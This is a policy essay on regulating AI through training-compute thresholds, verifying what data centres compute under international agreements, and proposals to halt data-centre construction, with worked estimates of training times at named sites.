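Order 14110 went further and applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity to the government, whatever they planned to do with it. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 H100s can reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, or 100,000 with 16-bit numbers. Building 3 at Google's Omaha site, with the equivalent of 111,000 H100s, would now qualify by itself, but the older Building 1, with 40,000, would not. Colossus 2 would exceed the threshold 22 times over.

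SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether a customer buying enough compute to train a covered model intended to deploy one, according to a summary on Legiplex. SB 53 and the RAISE Act dropped this approach and apply only to developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. At New Carlisle, for example, they place duties on Anthropic for the models it trains there, but none on Amazon for owning the chips. A company could double the size of a data centre without any new duty under the three laws now on the books, as long as it trained no new model above the threshold.

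### Forty-two hours at Colossus 2

The thresholds for models count a total number of operations, while a data centre's capacity is a rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Bernabei and colleagues describe the EU threshold as 10^25 operations per second. No site comes anywhere near that speed, and it would take about 4,500 data centres the size of Colossus 2 to reach it. Reaching a total of 10^25, however, takes Colossus 2 less than an afternoon:

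1. The site has 1.112 million H100-equivalents, each with a maximum of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Together they could do 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
2. If the chips achieve 30% of the maximum during training (an assumed figure), the site does 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Dividing 10^25 by that rate gives about 15,000 seconds, or 4.2 hours.
4. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, or about 42 hours.

The maximum in the first step is for 8-bit operations, so training with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long. The same calculation for other sites gives these times:

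| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 4.2 hours | 42 hours |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 4.6 hours | 46 hours |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| Google Omaha, Building 1 | 40,000 | 4.9 days | 49 days |
| A 10 MW site with H100s | 10,000 | 19.5 days | 195 days |

Large training runs often last for months, so every site in the table could pass 10^25 FLOP in an ordinary run, and all but the last could easily pass 10^26. A 100-day run needs only about 19,500 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP and about 2,000 to reach 10^25. Two thousand H100s use roughly 2 MW, and satellite searches are reliable only above about 10 MW, so a developer could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold at a site that satellites would probably miss.

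The thresholds also do little to distinguish between the leading developers. Of the five that Epoch AI compared, SpaceXAI had the least computing capacity at the end of 2025, about 620,000 H100-equivalents. If it had used all of it for one training run, it could have reached 10^26 operations in about three days. In August 2024, the largest known site would have needed more than three weeks.

A data centre's size still limits how large a training run can be. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could reach 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP and Horinger 4.2 × 10^26. A regulator worried only about runs above 10^27 FLOP could ignore Horinger, unless Huawei ran it for longer or linked it to other sites. Proposed treaties that would cap training runs rely on maximums like these, but a developer may stop far below what a site could do.

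### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figures. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

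This creates a gap in SB 53. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under the law, even if it is among the most capable in the world, so Anthropic could release it without publishing the transparency report required for frontier models. Anthropic would still have company-level duties if it had trained any model above that threshold. The EU threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of these models.

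The gap is likely to grow, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two. The computation needed would fall below the EU threshold after about 15 months. After two years, the number of H100s needed to do the training in 100 days would fall from 19,500 to 540, which would fit in part of an ordinary building.

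A steady sixfold rate is a simplification. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Small developers may therefore gain less than the average. This is only partly reassuring, because the fall from 10^26 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP happens at a scale where such designs work well.

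The most dangerous models may also need more compute than most of Anthropic's releases did. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could now produce an equally capable model with a third as many, which is still 10^26. He is guessing from outside the company, and Kaplan's statement gives reason to suspect that such guesses are too high. But Kaplan wrote about most models, so the exceptions may well include the strongest ones.

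Critics of the EU figure say it is too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that uses 10^25. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says that leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and that the rules would burden smaller developers. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

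Sacks overstates the distance to the frontier, given Kaplan's figures, but he is right that startups can reach 10^25 operations. On the assumptions used for Colossus 2, a training run of that size takes about 4.7 million H100-hours, which costs about $12 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. The price will fall as chips improve, so a low threshold with no test of company size would eventually apply to many firms that pose little risk.

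Sacks's complaint is a reason to raise the threshold, and the efficiency estimate is a reason to lower it. Which is right depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to catch every model able to do a particular kind of harm has to fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to supervise the leading developers may have to rise as the largest training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, which fits the second aim. So does SB 53, whose yearly review must keep the definition on models "at the frontier". Focusing on the frontier makes sense if society can prepare for the abilities of last year's models, for example by repairing the software weaknesses they could find. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could help to make one would be just as dangerous after others had overtaken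 it.

### Computing after and between training runs

A training threshold does not count the compute a company uses to run its models, although this can greatly increase what they get done. The scores of o1 and o3 depend partly on the long reasoning they do before each answer. A company can also run many copies of a model and have them share a task.

Site size is better evidence of how many copies of a model an owner can run at once. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters to produce each token, with two operations per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP per token. If inference achieved 10% of the maximum speed, Colossus 2 could produce about 220 million tokens a second, enough for 2.2 million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. Horinger could run about 160,000 copies. The 500 billion, the 10% and the 100 tokens are assumptions, but the ratio between the sites does not depend on them. If a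 model could carry out cyberattacks by itself, the owner of the larger site could run 14 times as many attacks at once.

Companies also use compute for research. A developer tries out many ideas in small experiments before it commits to a large run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for this work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to:

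- (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same amount of labour, including work done by AI, doubling the compute speeds up progress by about 37%, and ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as fast. The evaluator METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its faster researchers. The exact exponents are uncertain, but labour and compute almost certainly depend on each other, since an idea is of little use until somebody can test it. A large site could therefore contribute to a dangerous model years later, even if every run there stayed below 10^26 operations.

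SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would regulate research compute directly. It would limit the percentage of its compute that a very large developer could spend on frontier research, and would make such developers wait a set period before using a new model to speed up their own research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the period. A developer would count as very large if it met a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion a year on research, so nearly all startups would be exempt.

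Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think its exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP could make it ineffective, because a company could do its research with those models. They think progress is fast enough that a newly trained model below the threshold can probably beat an older, larger one, so the company would lose little by waiting to use the larger model. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Another weakness is that the limit is a percentage, so a company with twice as many chips could still do twice as much research.

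### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they only select models for closer review. A threshold used this way can include many harmless models, as long as it misses few dangerous ones and the review takes little effort. The EU's rules come closest to this, because their threshold is low, developers can contest the result and the Commission can add models that fall below it. SB 53 has no similar way to cover a capable model below 10^26.

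A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can test its abilities only once the model exists. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, someone may already be able to steal the weights or misuse the model inside the company. California's Department of Technology has to consider this timing when it reviews the definitions in SB 53, because the law requires it to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify.

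Combining compute with company size makes the filter cheaper for startups. It also fits the current market, where a few rich companies train the most capable models. The combination would fail if a thief acquired a dangerous model or if a small firm trained one, and falling training costs make a small firm training one more likely every year.

Other measures also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, and that developers could change the number by altering their training or the format of the test. A limit on loss might also lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. He would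 rather track several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination of measures would be harder to manipulate than one number, though it would also be harder to write into a law.

Lawmakers are moving towards testing models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In California, a report that the governor released in November recommends safety standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training as well as before release. None of these proposals is law yet.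 Even if they pass, officials will still need to decide which of the thousands of models that companies train each year to test first, and compute is probably the easiest criterion to start with.

The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to complete its first review of the 10^26 figure in SB 53 and recommend whether to change it. Less than a month before that deadline, Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's models this year fell below the figure.

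## How could inspectors check what a data centre is used for?

Laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely on figures that developers report themselves. A government can search or fine a domestic company that lies, but it has no such power over a rival state. An international limit on AI would therefore need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its promises. Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres are used only as their owners declare, and that there are no secret ones. They could start counting and guarding chips almost at once. Showing that the chips are not being used to train a forbidden model is much harder and would probably take several years of preparation.

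Four proposals cover most of the ideas. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, arranges verification methods in six layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), an Oxford report, assesses which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Scher and Lisa Thiergart had earlier surveyed the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International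 Agreements About AI Development*.

| Step | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs and financial records | A large site exists, or chips entered a country | Purchases and shipments | In use for other purposes (Wasil and colleagues) |
| Electricity records | A site uses steady power on the scale of a data centre | Total consumption | Exists, but little work links it to AI training (Wasil and colleagues) |
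| Counting chips | The site holds the chips its owner declared | Number, type and layout of chips | Possible at once, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Cameras and seals | Nobody has moved the chips | Movements of staff and equipment | Cameras possible at once, with access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Logs and re-running | The chips did the declared work | Code, data and weights, unless a neutral site protects them | Not today, likely within five years (Harack and colleagues) |
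| Power and network readings | The work resembles the declared work | Timing and volume of work | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff know of no violation, or report one | Whatever staff disclose | Among the soonest available (Baker and colleagues) |

The ratings are judgements by researchers, since no country has yet inspected another's data centres under an AI treaty.

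### Before anyone enters

Satellites can find a campus under construction and give a rough idea of its power, but they cannot identify the chips inside. Customs records can help. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's imports of AI chips with the number its declared data centres need. If a country had imported 80,000 chips but its declared sites held 50,000, its government would have to account for the other 30,000. The comparison misses smuggled chips and works poorly for a country that makes its own chips, as China does.

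Electricity records are useful because an AI data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a 10 MW site, but the site would not be its only such customer. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined estimated capacity of more than 10 GW, and that smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. Even at a confirmed AI site, power is only a rough guide to computing capacity.

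Governments can use these methods without permission from the country they are watching. Arms-control negotiators call them national technical means. These methods are probably most useful for testing a country's declarations and helping inspectors decide where to go.

### Counting chips and keeping them in place

Once inside, inspectors would compare the identification numbers on the chips with the owner's list. Assuming ten seconds per chip, a team of ten would need about 15 working days to check all of the roughly 440,000 chips at Colossus 2. A random sample would be quicker. If 1% of the chips on the list were missing, checking 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time. But 1% of Colossus 2's chips have the computing capacity of 11,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in under 18 days. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same reliability.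 A strict treaty would therefore need a full count at the start and some way to keep it accurate.

Inspectors could put numbered seals on server racks to see whether anyone has opened them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already does this with containers. Racks would need opening more often than those containers, however, because chips fail. If 9% failed each year, the rate Forethought took from Meta's experience, Colossus 2 would need about 110 replacements a day. Inspectors would have to stay on site, or cameras would have to record every repair.

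*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections and live video tours led by an auditor as "relatively established". Both intrude on the operator, but remote video inspections do so mainly during equipment setup. Ansari rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring by itself.

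Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. The server would send a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back, so a reply within that time would show that the chip was no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers would narrow the area down. This would reveal little else about the site and spare inspectors many visits, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. MIRI's *Summary* of the earlier survey warns that today's chips were not built to resist a well-funded attacker. Wasil and colleagues put location tracking among the methods that need the most research.

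### Checking the logs

A complete count still would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. The operator could keep a log of all their work, but the inspectors would need a way to test the log without seeing the company's secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could do this, and it combines well with a method that Scher and Thiergart discuss, repeating a sample of the work:

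1. As the chips work, the operator's system records the code, data and model they are using.
2. The system turns each record into a short string called a cryptographic commitment and sends it to the inspectors. The string does not reveal the record, but if the operator later altered the record, the two would no longer match.
3. The inspectors pick some records at random. The operator sends them, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure.
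4. Computers there confirm that the records match the strings, repeat the work and compare the results.
5. Only the verdict leaves the neutral data centre.

If 1% of a data centre's computing log were false, inspectors who reran 300 randomly chosen pieces of the logged work would catch at least one false piece about 95% of the time, assuming a rerun always exposed a false record. But the same calculation can give slightly different results each time it runs, so the test has to allow for those differences without accepting false records.

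Inspectors would also have to account for chip time that does not appear in the log. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 30% of maximum 8-bit speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 470,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.3% of the month to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would have to account for only about 35%. These shares depend on the assumed speed. A more efficient run would fit into less unexplained time, so the operator would have to account for more of the month. Baker and colleagues list estimating a site's best possible efficiency as an open research problem.

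The commitments in step 2 could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from separate equipment on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using network equipment to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of what it computed. Inspectors would need other methods to interpret that evidence and to search for chips outside the cluster.

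Harack and colleagues are doubtful about adding new monitoring features to the AI chips themselves. A foreign government could not examine all of a finished chip without destroying it, so it might suspect that the feature had a second purpose. The new chips would also take years to replace the old ones. They think separate devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one such device, a guard processor that sits beside the AI chip and can save copies of its memory. Several months seems optimistic for equipment that has to withstand a hostile state, especially since the neutral data centre does not exist either.

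Chips that detect what they are being used for have a small precedent. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners, who had far fewer resources than a government, had found ways around the limit by the following year.

### Reading the power cable

Training also has physical effects that a sensor can detect. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the pattern of the declared work, which was running a model for users and standing idle, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes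 of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Kimpson's program did not need examples of forbidden training, an important advantage over programs that learn from them. Kimpson reports that programs in two earlier studies identified training with 97 or 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises they had not seen before. Kimpson's program did need an accurate and complete recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupted that recording, the program could miss training without any sign that it had failed, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

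The result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but a large site would be much harder to monitor. At the same false alarm rate, 440,000 chips would produce about 50,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore alarms unless they occurred on many chips at once, since a large run needs thousands of chips. Kimpson also did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to evade the detector. One meter for a whole site would be cheaper but would give weaker evidence, partly because companies already smooth their power demand to protect the grid.

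Limiting network speeds could prevent some training rather than detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending text takes little capacity. On the earlier assumptions about inference, 128 H100s would produce about 25,000 tokens a second, which would take less than 1 megabit a second to send. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, sending the gradient for a model with a trillion numbers just once would take more than 18 days. Even the newer version of DiLoCo was tested with 2,000 to 5,000 megabits a second, on a much smaller model.

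This restriction looks like one of the better options, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code. It would also slow the theft of model weights. But it would hinder permitted training, and each group could still train a model alone. In 100 days, 128 H100s could perform 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft treaty bans training but far above the level at which its monitoring begins.

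### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | What it aims to control | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Training runs and data centres above an agreed limit | Ten overlapping methods, none reliable alone |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips used for several months | Six layers, each meant to be sufficient if complete |
| Harack and colleagues | Computation in large and small data centres | Monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre |
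| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, training and some research | Monitored sites with inspectors present |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The last three need little new technology, so states could introduce them soonest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. It gave three people $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' cash. A similar reward might tempt an engineer at a secret data centre to report it, but would be much less tempting in a country that imprisons whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many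 people know of the violation and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues say an agreement should not depend on staff alone.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to the six layers, while Wasil and colleagues count them among their ten main methods. But neither group thinks images could show what a known site is computing. A more important difference is scale. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave out activity that uses fewer than thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that companies will learn to train AI models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so their methods would have to work at small sites too.

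The MIRI draft has the lowest limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing these rules, possibly for decades. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until better technology allowed fewer visits.

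Training time helps explain the limit of 16 H100s. On the usual assumptions, they would need about 3.3 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single legal cluster could hardly break the ban. However, it could pass 10^22 FLOP in 12 days. It would then need approval, and nobody would be on site to enforce that requirement.

Better algorithms would gradually make the limit useless. Today, finishing a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 195 H100s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about 2.3 years, 16 H100s could train an equally capable model in 100 days. At the newer estimate of sixfold a year, that point would come in about 1.4 years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it unavoidable, and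 they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

Scher and colleagues are right that a fixed limit on chips could not last without a limit on research. But the limit on research would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre or any unusual equipment. States would depend on interviews, informers and surveillance of scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would create a greater risk of tyranny. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that companies can make it safe, will not think the danger justifies these powers.

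### What nuclear inspections can teach

Most of these proposals borrow from arms control. The IAEA combines records of nuclear material with on-site inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, so a country would have to evade several checks at once. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed up to 18 inspections a year in which each side counted the other's warheads and bombers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice.

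Better verification can also make a treaty possible. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of checking in the late cold war helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree on the 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. Inspectors would have one similar advantage with AI, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so they could follow new chips from there to the data centre.

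The comparison with weapons inspections is weaker once the chips are in use. Having too many warheads is itself a violation, but 100,000 AI chips could be training a banned model or answering homework questions, and the owner can switch between the two with software. A finished training run may also leave nothing except a file, whereas enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can detect long afterwards.

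The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms and hardware improve, so AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Secrecy is a problem for nuclear inspectors too, but most AI chips belong to private companies whose code and weights are worth billions. Armies and spy agencies may also use the same chips. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can also help a rival. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that inspectors can enter the data centres without seeing the equipment.

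New START also shows that even proven inspection methods cannot be used once one government no longer wants inspectors there. Its inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### How small a site would inspectors have to find?

Satellites find the largest sites easily, but the treaty proposals would restrict much smaller ones. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and those it misses tend to be below 100 MW. At Colossus 2's ratio of about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 100 MW site would hold 118,000, more than 7,000 times the MIRI limit. The time it would need to break a limit on training follows from three steps:

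1. With 8-bit numbers and 30% of maximum speed, as assumed for Colossus 2, the site does 7.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
2. Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 1.43 million seconds, or about 17 days. With 16-bit numbers it would take about 33 days.
3. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which take a hundredth of the time, or about four hours.

The same calculation gives these results for smaller sites:

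| IT power | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the MIRI limit | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 118,000 | 7,375 | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 10 MW | 11,800 | 738 | 40 hours | 165 days |
| 1 MW | 1,180 | 74 | 17 days | 4.5 years |
| 14 kW | 16 | 1 | 3.3 years | More than 300 years |

The 100 MW figure reflects what a small research group can find using public information, not a physical limit on what cameras can detect. Joshua Clymer's program worked down to about 10 MW, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. Even so, 10 MW is more than 700 times the power of a cluster at the MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster uses less power than a fast charger for electric cars, and no satellite could pick it out under a roof.

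The problem is worse if operators deliberately hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they could not fully rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. The eight proposals they compared, including the four described here, focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They think the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as thresholds come down.

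Chip records could close some of the gap. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. They expect investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million. A hidden cluster could be no larger than that, and the missing chips probably belong to many ordinary companies. But a million would still be enough for more than 60,000 clusters at the MIRI limit. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, the untraced stock could not grow and would shrink as old chips failed.

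Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* is more optimistic. It argues that a large secret project would have trouble finding enough money, land and chips, and that even if the work were spread across several data centres, each would still be too big to hide. Small sites would also need large amounts of fibre between them, and laying it would attract attention. The argument is convincing for a training run that needs hundreds of megawatts, but much less so for the MIRI limits, which a single 1 MW site could break in 17 days without long cables. DiLoCo also weakens the point about fibre, because it can use ordinary connections.

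Satellites would be far more useful under a looser treaty. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A 100 MW site would need about 165 days to reach that limit and a 10 MW site about 4.5 years, so a country would have to hide a fairly large site for a long time. States that wanted to rely mainly on satellites would have to accept a limit of roughly that size, and then either lower it as algorithms improved or accept more dangerous models below it.

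### Would governments agree to inspections?

In late 2026 the United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about opening their data centres to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. At the same summit, the two leaders also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they said humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be exceptionally hard to check. Harack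 and colleagues rate rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable of the agreements they studied, even after five years of work.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a much broader agreement. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. A framework could require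 tests of models for dangerous abilities without requiring searches of data centres for secret training runs.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the companies also disagree, with leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX calling for a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. An agreement that American executives signed with Trump in September relies mainly on self-regulation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

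Export controls may offer a more practical start. The United States already wants to know whether chips it allows companies to sell abroad stay with the approved buyer, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that video inspections and similar checks could later support wider agreements. Buyers who need American chips have a strong reason to accept such checks, but China has much less reason to because it is building its own chips in response to the controls.

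Inspections could also begin with shared computing. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of GPUs for poorer countries. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because the members run the institution together and can see what it does. Inspectors could practise using logs, seals and sensors at such a site, where the owners would have nothing to hide from one another.

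Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027. Harack and colleagues expect developing reliable checks on computation to take up to five years of serious work, and governments have barely started. A framework that met the deadline could include chip counts, cameras and interviews, but its members would still have to trust each other about what the chips were computing.

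## Should the building of large data centres be halted?

A government can block a data centre without knowing what its chips would compute. Officials can refuse a permit, and a large building site is hard to hide if the owner builds anyway. A halt on construction therefore appeals both to people worried about AI and to people worried about their electricity bills. Hundreds of American cities and counties, and a few states, have paused building in some form. Such a pause can protect a town or give a state time to write better rules. But a halt in one country would be a slow way to make AI safer, and it would not affect much of what makes models more capable.

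### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in the Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills went to committee, and neither had moved further by August. An early Associated Press report, published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

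The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or that cool their hardware with liquid. Construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished halls and could not start new ones. Putting newer chips into an old hall would probably count as upgrading, although the bill does not define the word.

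The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the companies' wealth;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and receive no subsidies;
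- the communities affected can approve or reject each new site;
- new sites create union jobs.

Ocasio-Cortez's office calls the halt temporary, but some of these conditions are nearly impossible to meet if read literally. Even a data centre that ran entirely on solar power would cause some emissions. Congress could pass a law declaring the conditions met, but opponents of a project could then argue in court that the project broke them.

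The evidence in the bill also gives little support to its remedy, because none of the statements it quotes calls for a halt to building data centres. Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as supporters of a pause or slowdown. Both said they would support one if other countries joined in, but the bill has no such condition. The bill also quotes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later appeal to prohibit superintelligence.

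### New York's order and the Texas pause

New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on large data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. The order pauses discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more until a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has said this will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out. The order exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among others. Projects whose permit applications the state had already declared complete can also go ahead, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026).

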